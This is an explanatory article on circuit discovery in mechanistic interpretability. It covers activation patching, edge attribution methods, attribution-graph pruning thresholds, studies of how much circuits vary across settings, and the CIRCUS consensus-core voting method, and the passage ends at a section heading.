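# Consensus cores in circuit discovery: keeping the edges and features that recur across settings

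## Circuits, attribution graphs and pruning thresholds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Software now finds circuits automatically, but the result can change with settings such as how strict a cut-off to apply or which inputs to compare. A consensus core is the part of the circuit that recurs across many settings. Understanding what recurs, and why the rest does not, requires some knowledge of what an edge in the graph represents and how discovery methods remove edges.

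### A network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every candidate next token a score, called a logit, and the logits determine the tokens' probabilities.

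Each attention head or MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. This makes it natural to represent the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take the heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every later one, which carries the first node's output into the second node's input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that circuit researchers study most often, has 32,491 such edges. A circuit is a small subset of these edges that still connects the input to the logits.

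The analyst chooses what counts as a node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists finer options, including single neurons or a separate node for each token position.

### Testing an edge

Activation patching tests whether an edge in a model affects its output. For example, a competent model prefers "are" to "is" after the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet", while the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" reverses the preference. The analyst runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, the intermediate values inside the network. The analyst then runs the model on the clean prompt, giving one edge its corrupted value and letting everything else proceed as usual. If the probability of "are" minus that of "is" drops, the edge was carrying information that contributed to the preference.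 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that patching an edge is more specific than patching a node, because only one destination receives the altered value, whereas a patched node changes the input of everything downstream.

Ablation is the broader term for replacing an activation to see what depends on it. The replacement can be zero, the mean over a set of prompts, or the value from another input. Miller and colleagues favour the last two because zeros can push a network far outside its usual range of activations. A mean or a value from a similar prompt removes only the information that varies between the prompts and leaves things such as general grammar processing intact.

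Patching also works in reverse, by restoring one clean activation during a run on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting an activation in a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while restoring one in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example with the words "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head passes on "Nobel" and a neuron one layer later combines it with "Peace". Corrupting the word embeddings, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. Restoring the neuron's output repairs the behaviour, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Redundant components show the opposite pattern. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so a test of necessity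 misses both.

Testing a whole circuit means intervening on everything outside it. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ equal 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Hanna and colleagues set the input of each node $v$ to

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u .$$

This intervention gives the ordinary clean run if the circuit contains every edge and the corrupted run if it contains none. A circuit is faithful if the model's behaviour stays roughly the same under the intervention. To compare tasks, they rescale the circuit's performance $m$ to a faithfulness of $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. For example, if the full model scores 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3.4 has a faithfulness of 0.85. They aimed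 for this level with 1–2% of the edges.

Another way to test a circuit is to paste its clean activations into a corrupted run and check whether performance returns. Miller and colleagues show that this test is looser, because clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through edges outside it. Corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation procedure as well as the circuit.

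### Discovery on heads and MLP blocks

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates the patching that researchers used to do by hand. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing an edge's value with the corrupted one and measuring how much further the output distribution moves from the full model's. This distance is usually KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the increase is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so a higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found manually. The order of testing can affect the result,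 and did in one of their experiments, because each test runs on a graph that earlier deletions have already thinned.

One forward pass per edge is expensive. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the passes with a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use a first-order Taylor expansion, which scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

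$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

the change in the edge's value multiplied by the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once. The analyst then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still matched manually found circuits better overall than ACDC did, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are an imperfect standard. EAP can miss an important edge when the loss is flat at the clean input, because the gradient there is near zero and so is the edge's score, even if corrupting the edge would badly hurt the model's performance. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, adds integrated gradients, which average the gradient over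 several points (they use five) on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. On their six tasks, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

Neither method determines how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, sometimes 2,000, and found that a greedy search through the scores gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) instead keeps the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of the model's performance. Researchers have to choose the edge count $k$ or the performance target, just as they choose $\tau$. The whole family of methods also needs a matched corrupted input for every prompt, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes for EAP and EAP-IG.

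### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLP blocks are also large units that do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons tend to respond to several concepts at once. Transcoders are an attempt at better units. A transcoder is a small auxiliary network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input by way of a much wider layer in which only a few entries are active at a time:

$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

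Here $x$ is the block's input, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and $f$ is a function that keeps activations non-negative. Each entry of $a$ is a feature, and many have a readable meaning, such as "the end of a plural noun subject". A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds its graphs from such features. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder alone changes many of the model's predictions. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the top next token matched the original's on about half of a test set. The paper therefore makes a local replacement model for each prompt, which adds back the transcoder's reconstruction errors as constants and holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. This model matches the original's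 output exactly, but only on that prompt, and within it the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.

An attribution graph is a map of those effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times the linear weight connecting the two, so a feature's input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group feed features that promote the right first letters, and these feed a "say DAG" feature and the logit.

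With attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. Influence from error nodes has no interpretation. Attribution graphs can also be built without transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) uses ordinary MLP neurons and keeps those whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target.

These graphs became easy to produce once Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements the method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. A user supplies a single prompt and does not need a corrupted version of it.

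### Pruning by cumulative influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To cut the graph down, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output, through every path. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide by the sum over all edges entering the same target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with $A_{ji}$ the share of node $j$'s input that comes from node $i$. Then $A^2$ holds the influence along two-step paths, $A^3$ along three-step paths, and the total is

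$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

A node's influence on the output is its entry in $B$ for each logit, weighted by that logit's probability and summed.

A toy graph makes this concrete. Suppose one logit, with weight 1, receives 3 from a feature and −1 from a token, while the feature receives 2 from the same token and 2 from an error node. After normalising, the logit gets 0.75 of its input from the feature and 0.25 from the token, and the feature gets half from each of its sources. The token's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.5 through the feature, or 0.625. The feature has 0.75 and the error node 0.375. (The minus sign has vanished: an edge that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.)

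Next, the algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them from the top until their running share of the total reaches a node threshold. Suppose five nodes carry 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3% of the influence, so that the running totals are 50, 75, 90, 97 and 100%. A threshold of 0.6 keeps two nodes, 0.8 keeps three and 0.95 keeps four. A higher number prunes less, the reverse of ACDC's $\tau$. The published pseudocode applies a slightly different rule to nodes and keeps only those whose running total stays within the threshold:

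| Node threshold | Smallest set that reaches it | Nodes whose running total stays within it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 |

In a graph with hundreds of nodes, a difference of one hardly matters.

After pruning nodes, the algorithm recomputes influence on those that remain. It scores each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it enters, or by the logit's probability if it enters a logit. It then keeps the smallest set of edges whose combined scores reach the edge threshold. Ameisen and colleagues usually set the thresholds to about 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and report that this leaves roughly ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges.

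Influence is calculated on the graph, so it may not match the effect of an ablation in the real model. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's computed influence on another and the measured effect of ablating the first was 0.72. That is high enough to make influence a sensible way of ranking, but individual edges may still be wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of pruning thresholds arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph that a person can read. The worked example in the circuit-tracer paper prunes edges at 0.95, while the package's documentation page on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists 0.98 as the default. The node and edge thresholds also have different effects. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) contrasts a node threshold of 0.6 and an edge threshold of 0.99, which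 leave few nodes but many edges, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, which leave many nodes but few edges. Each pair of thresholds is a configuration, and each configuration returns its own edge set, or view, of the same attribution graph. An edge may appear in one view and be missing from another, so the analyst has to decide whether to report it.

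## How much a circuit changes with the analyst's settings

The first step, before combining any circuits, is to run the discovery method many times under different settings and measure how much the resulting circuits differ. The analyst can mention a few differing edges in a footnote, but if most edges change, the circuit from a single setting is a poor description of the model.

### Measuring overlap

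The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}.$$

Suppose two views have 10 edges each and share 8. Together they contain 12 different edges, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share only 5, the overlap falls to 5/15, or 0.33. With more than two views, researchers usually average the overlap over all pairs.

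Jaccard overlap also falls when circuits differ in size. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge one, their Jaccard overlap is only 0.1, but their containment, the share of the smaller circuit that the larger one includes, is 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a median containment of 0.93 and a median Jaccard overlap of 0.53 across random seeds for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

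Circuits can also overlap by chance. Two random circuits of $k$ edges, drawn from a model with $N$ edges, have an expected overlap of about $k/(2N-k)$. For 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small this is 0.003, so even an overlap of 0.1 is far above chance. But if each circuit contains half of the candidate edges, the expected overlap rises to 0.33. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), repeated extraction from the same model checkpoint gave overlaps of 0.78–0.80, but for sparse checkpoints, random selections of the same size reached 0.75–0.77.

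High overlap does not guarantee that a circuit is task-specific or faithful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks in the Gemma-2 models and finds overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 when the units are whole components. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG circuits, even though both shared most of their nodes with circuits from earlier causal experiments.

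### Drawing the data again

Methods such as EAP-IG average each edge's score over a set of prompts, so the circuit they return is an estimate from a sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this estimate varies. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than" (completing a date range with a later year).

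For each dataset they made 100 bootstrap resamples and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each. A bootstrap resample draws prompts at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. In separate experiments they generated new datasets of the same kind, or paraphrased the prompts. The mean overlap between circuits was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 on new datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. The separate results vary widely:

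| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
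| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The paraphrase average leaves out subject-verb agreement, where bootstrap circuits were fairly stable. On the five rows that have all three numbers, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, a wider gap than in the headline figures. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement are also less impressive than they look, because the circuit had only one edge under nearly all settings.

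Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones does, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error (the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's) was 0.66 under bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets. The datasets probably differed by more than sampling noise, so resampling may not explain the whole gap in overlap.

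Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples to be called stable. They stress that the field has not yet agreed on a principled threshold. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one-edge circuit meets their suggested minimum.

They also point out that Jaccard overlap treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted measure might reveal a stable "functional core" with a changing periphery. Their edge counts give this idea some support. They collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits came from a small part of the network. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10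 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%. Their frequency table lists four edges above 80%, although they report seven in the accompanying text. No edge appeared in all 330 circuits, so a strict core would have been empty.

### How noisy scores become different circuits

Some of the instability is present even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time, on IOI and greater-than. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. When they used EAP's gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

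Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise in an edge's score, but slowly. If each edge's score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 0.1, so two edges with true means of 1.00 and 0.95 will often change rank order from one sample to the next. If the standard deviation were 0.5, as with exact patching, 25 prompts would give the same precision.

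Two edges can swap ranks without changing the circuit if both score far above the cut-off, but near the cut-off a tiny change in score can determine which one is included. A circuit whose cut-off falls among many edges with similar scores will therefore be unstable, even if its strongest edges never change. Méloux and colleagues argue that this applies beyond the EAP family, since any method that averages scores over a finite dataset and then selects a sparse set of edges can amplify small fluctuations.

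A better estimate of each edge's effect should then give more stable circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this with a method they call CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies its average slope by the total change in an activation, which implicitly assumes that the activation changes at a steady rate over the steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. CEAP instead multiplies each slope by the change that occurs in that step:

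$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1}-a^k\right),$$

where $M$ is the output metric, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of $K$ steps, and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. Suppose there are two steps, the slope is 3 in the first and 1 in the second, and the activation rises by 1 entirely during the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, the average slope times the total change. CEAP gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, because the steep part of the path occurred while the activation was standing still.

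Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts each from a pool of about 10,000, ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each sample, and compared the circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. Some of the disagreement between samples therefore comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it without collecting more data.

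### Changing the method or the test

Variants of one method can return very different circuits even on fixed data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its relatives on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with a reference circuit, the median of the seven. On greater-than, the reference circuit came from summing and patching in means. A version of EAP-IG that takes the median and patches in corrupted values had an overlap of 0.086 with it. On IOI, a method that averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted endpoints had an overlap of 0.071 with the reference.

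These circuits are tiny. The two greater-than circuits have 10 and 28 edges and share three, an overlap of 0.086. The IOI circuits have nine and six edges and share one. Both greater-than circuits have a circuit error of about 0.2, so this test gives little reason to prefer either. On IOI, the nine-edge circuit disagrees with the full model on 69% of prompts, as does the reference circuit under one of the two configurations that returned it. It is hard to justify calling either an explanation of the behaviour.

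A difference in circuit size explains an even lower score in the same experiments. On IOI in the original Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration returned 448 edges, while the reference circuit had seven. Their overlap was 0.016, which is 7/448, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. Measuring the share of the smaller circuit's edges that appear in the larger would have given a perfect score.

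The way researchers test a circuit also affects what they conclude about it. In 2024, before these studies of variance, Miller and colleagues took a published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small, found by hand, and kept it fixed while changing the ablation. They list six choices that define such a test:

- the granularity of the graph
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
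- the token positions
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

In the original evaluation, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the other name's). Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% or below 0% with other reasonable evaluation choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it. They suggest that the original researchers would have been much less confident in the circuit, and might have included different edges, if they had started with a different test.

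A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Wu and colleagues later found that extreme scores on single prompts usually occur where the full model's effect is close to zero, so even a small gap becomes very large after the division.

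### Crossing seven choices at once

The experiments so far mostly change one or two settings at a time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven together: the discovery objective, the ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and covers one model and one task, GPT-2 small on IOI.

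The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how those systems work, and circuits are a possible source of this information. Mahale therefore wrote a fixed rule that turns each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour mainly resides (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). If two analysts' settings lead to different statements, the statement "flips".

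One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Only 7,561 of these produced a claim, because in the other 52.3% no circuit met the size threshold. Almost all combinations using the comprehensiveness metric produced a claim, but 78% of those using sufficiency did not. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the circuits that met the threshold, up from 25% of the combinations in the original design.

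The median overlap between pairs of surviving circuits was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. The statement about where the behaviour is and how the circuit is structured differed between the two circuits in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, that the behaviour is in the early layers and the circuit is distributed, came from 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common, that the behaviour is in the late layers and the circuit is sparse, came from 28.5%.

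#### The effect of circuit size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with about a third at the bottom of this range and more than a quarter at the top. A 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%. Mahale's counts for each size imply that about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit had always contained every edge of the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% therefore mostly reflects the mixture of sizes, and is poor evidence of how much circuits of similar size differ.

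Size also inflates the flip rate, since it is part of the statement. Mahale separates out its effect:

| Pairs compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, size removed from the statement | 57.3% |
| Pairs of equal size | 27.5% |
| Pairs of equal size, size removed from the statement | 27.1% |

Even two circuits of equal size disagree about which layers matter in 27.5% of cases. This average includes the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which all agree. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the rate is between 34% and 58%, depending on the size. Random circuits of matched size disagree more often overall, in 42.3% of cases, so discovery does find something beyond chance.

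#### Agreement in function

A low overlap would matter less if the different edges did the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports just such a case, in which structurally distinct circuits implement the same computation. Mahale tested this possibility by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but much of that can happen by chance. Two circuits that are each right 80% of the time, independently, will agree on 68% of prompts (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

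$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Mahale found 0.015, and values no higher than 0.047 at any circuit size.

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. This is reasonable for the pool as a whole, but it does not imply that each circuit implements a different working mechanism. Accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, and circuits that perform this badly may disagree only because their answers are close to guesses. Where accuracy reached 95%, there were few errors to compare. Kappa would be more informative if all the circuits had passed the same faithfulness test.

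#### A rule for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst first lists the settings that a competent person could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. The analyst then runs all combinations and finds $\pi^*$, the share that lead to the most common claim. The claim is fit to file at a tolerance $\alpha$ if

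$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha .$$

At a tolerance of 0.2, for example, at least 80% of the combinations must agree. For the IOI statement, 41.1% agreed. Mahale also tried coarser and finer statements, and even one with two possible answers reached just 72.9% agreement.

A regulator can apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct. But a filer can pass more easily by listing a few similar settings, and the citation requirement only partly prevents this. The share also depends on how many combinations use each option, so the surplus of comprehensiveness circuits affects the 41.1%. The rule tests whether a claim is stable, and a claim can be stable because every method on the list makes the same mistake, so the filer still has to show that it is true.

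The IOI statement would still have been unstable if any one setting had been fixed. The evaluation metric had the largest effect, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when the metric was held constant. Holding the random seed constant lowered the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Layer bands are coarse, however, so a new sample of prompts could change many edges without changing the statement. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, which is from a different architecture family, but had not run it when the preprint appeared.

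### Three sources of variation

These studies mix three things that can make circuits differ. Sampling noise arises because the analyst has a finite set of prompts. Approximation error arises because a method such as EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge instead of measuring it. The remaining differences arise because some settings change the causal question, so that an edge's true effect changes with them. One way to write this is

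$$\hat S(e)=\mu_q(e)+b_m(e)+\varepsilon_D(e),$$

where $\hat S(e)$ is the edge's estimated score, $\mu_q(e)$ is its true average effect for question $q$, $b_m(e)$ is the error of method $m$, and $\varepsilon_D(e)$ is the error from using dataset $D$.

Sampling noise raises an edge's score in some datasets and lowers it in others. If the edge's true effect is well above the cut-off, the edge will enter most of the circuits, and a vote across resamples can recover it. Repeating the same method on new data will not remove approximation error, but a vote across methods can if their errors differ. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, so they may miss some of the same edges, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and exact patching.

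Analysts who use different settings can be asking different questions, so their circuits can differ without any error to average away. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a small transformer, so that the right circuit is known in advance. Their program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt changes nothing, and the edge does not belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so under that method the edge does belong.

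An edge can belong to the circuit under zero ablation but not under ablation with values from other prompts, or the reverse, and both answers are correct. ACDC and two other discovery methods failed to match the circuit assumed to be correct for one task because that circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated values from other prompts. Once Miller and colleagues matched the type of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. If half the configurations in a vote use zeros and half use values from other prompts, such an edge gets a stability score of 0.5. More data or more exact patching would not change that score, but adding more configurations that use zeros would.

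The same problem occurs in trained models. On IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that for granted and wants to know how the model selects the right name. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit changed with the strength of the random noise they used to corrupt prompts, which they describe as a change in the experimental question. Rewording a prompt can also change the question, since Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates activate different circuits.

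An analyst can partly separate the three sources of disagreement by experiment. Disagreement that shrinks with more prompts is sampling noise, and disagreement that shrinks with exact patching is approximation error. If circuits still differ with many prompts and exact patching, the settings probably measure different things. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability alone does not prove non-identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Mahale's grid mixes all three sources, so its flip rate of 73.2% is not an error rate.

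When an analyst varies only the pruning thresholds on a single attribution graph, the prompt and edge weights stay fixed, so any errors in the weights are the same in every pruned version. Changing a threshold only changes how much of the computed influence the graph must retain. A vote across thresholds can identify edges that survive both lenient and severe pruning, but it cannot correct a wrong weight.

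## Building a consensus core from several pruning thresholds

CIRCUS, short for Circuit Consensus under Uncertainty via Stability Ensembles, is a method for running such a vote. Parekh applied it to attribution graphs from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, on short factual prompts such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt has its own vote, so a core describes how the model completes one sentence. The result depends heavily on which thresholds the analyst chooses, and with a badly chosen set, the vote just returns one of the input circuits.

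### The procedure

The analyst computes one attribution graph and prunes it under $B$ configurations, which gives $B$ views, $E^{(1)}$ to $E^{(B)}$. The stability score of an edge is the fraction of views that contain it:

$$s(e)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\left[e\in E^{(b)}\right],$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if view $b$ contains the edge and 0 if it does not. The core at cut-off $\tau$ is the set of edges that score at least that much:

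$$C_\tau=\{e : s(e)\ge\tau\}.$$

(This $\tau$ is unrelated to ACDC's.) Parekh uses $\tau=1$, the strict core, for the main results and suggests lower values for exploration.

The scores also sort the edges of the union into three tiers. Edges with $s(e)=1$ form the core. Edges with $0.5 \le s(e) < 1$ are contingent, and Parekh recommends reporting them next to the core as possible alternative pathways. Parekh labels everything below 0.5 noise and flags it for rejection.

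The method adds little compute because attribution, the slow step, runs only once. Pruning, voting and measuring the core took 0.19 seconds in total, which added 5.5% to the time of a single attribution run. Varying the prompts or the transcoder would require a new graph each time.

### An example with eight edges

Suppose a graph has eight edges, *a* to *h*, and four configurations return these views:

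| Edge | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | $s(e)$ | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1 | core |
| *b* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 0.75 | contingent |
| *c* | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 0.75 | contingent |
| *d* | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.75 | contingent |
| *e* | ✓ | | | | 0.25 | noise |
| *f* | | ✓ | | | 0.25 | noise |
| *g* | | | | ✓ | 0.25 | noise |
| *h* | | | ✓ | | 0.25 | noise |

The strict core is {*a*}, and the core at 0.75 is {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}. Neither set is one of the four views, so voting here gives results that no single configuration returned.

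An edge that appears in at least one of four views can only score 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so any cut-off above 0.25 and up to 0.5 gives the same core. Requiring "at least half" of the views is also stricter for some numbers of views than for others, since an edge must appear in two of four views (50%), two of three (67%) or five of nine (56%).

Strict cores are sensitive to a single unusual configuration, while cores at lower cut-offs are sensitive to how many similar configurations the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a fifth configuration that returns {*b*, *c*, *d*}, edge *a* drops to 0.8 and the strict core becomes empty, since one view without an edge is enough to exclude it. The core at 0.75 keeps all four of its edges. If the fifth configuration instead returns a copy of view 1, the strict core does not change, but *b* and *c* rise to 0.8 while *d* falls to 0.6. Edge *d* therefore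 leaves the core at 0.75, even though the new view adds no information.

CIRCUS also scores each edge separately, without checking that the surviving edges connect. Suppose one view contains a path from a token through feature F to the logit, and another contains a path from the same token through F and then feature G to the logit. The two views share only the edge from the token to F, so the strict core is that single edge and doesn't reach the logit. CIRCUS doesn't repair such gaps, so anyone who wants to read a core as a chain of steps has to check first that its edges connect.

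### Adding edges in a second round

If the strict core retains too little of the graph's influence, Parekh offers an optional second round called boosting. Boosting sets the weights of all core edges to zero, recomputes the influence of the remaining edges, and adds them from strongest to weakest until the added edges account for a chosen fraction of this residual influence. The boosted circuit is $C_1\cup C_2$, where $C_1$ is the strict core and $C_2$ is the set of added edges.

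In Parekh's example the fraction is 90%, and the second round adds 35,725 edges to a core of 625. The total of 36,350 is larger than the union of all the views, which has 25,478 edges, so at least 10,872 of the added edges appeared in no view. Because the second round can add any edge in the graph, whether or not it recurs, the boosted circuit is no longer a consensus core in any useful sense. Parekh also gives a compact version with 9,546 edges and a pruned one with 18,690, about 15 and 30 times the size of the core.

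Zeroing the core also cuts every path that runs through it. If the second round measures influence along paths to the output, as the pruning algorithm does, it will assign zero influence to any edge into a core feature whose only paths to the output ran through core edges. The second round will therefore tend to find paths that bypass the core and miss minor inputs to it.

### Why nested thresholds make the vote pointless

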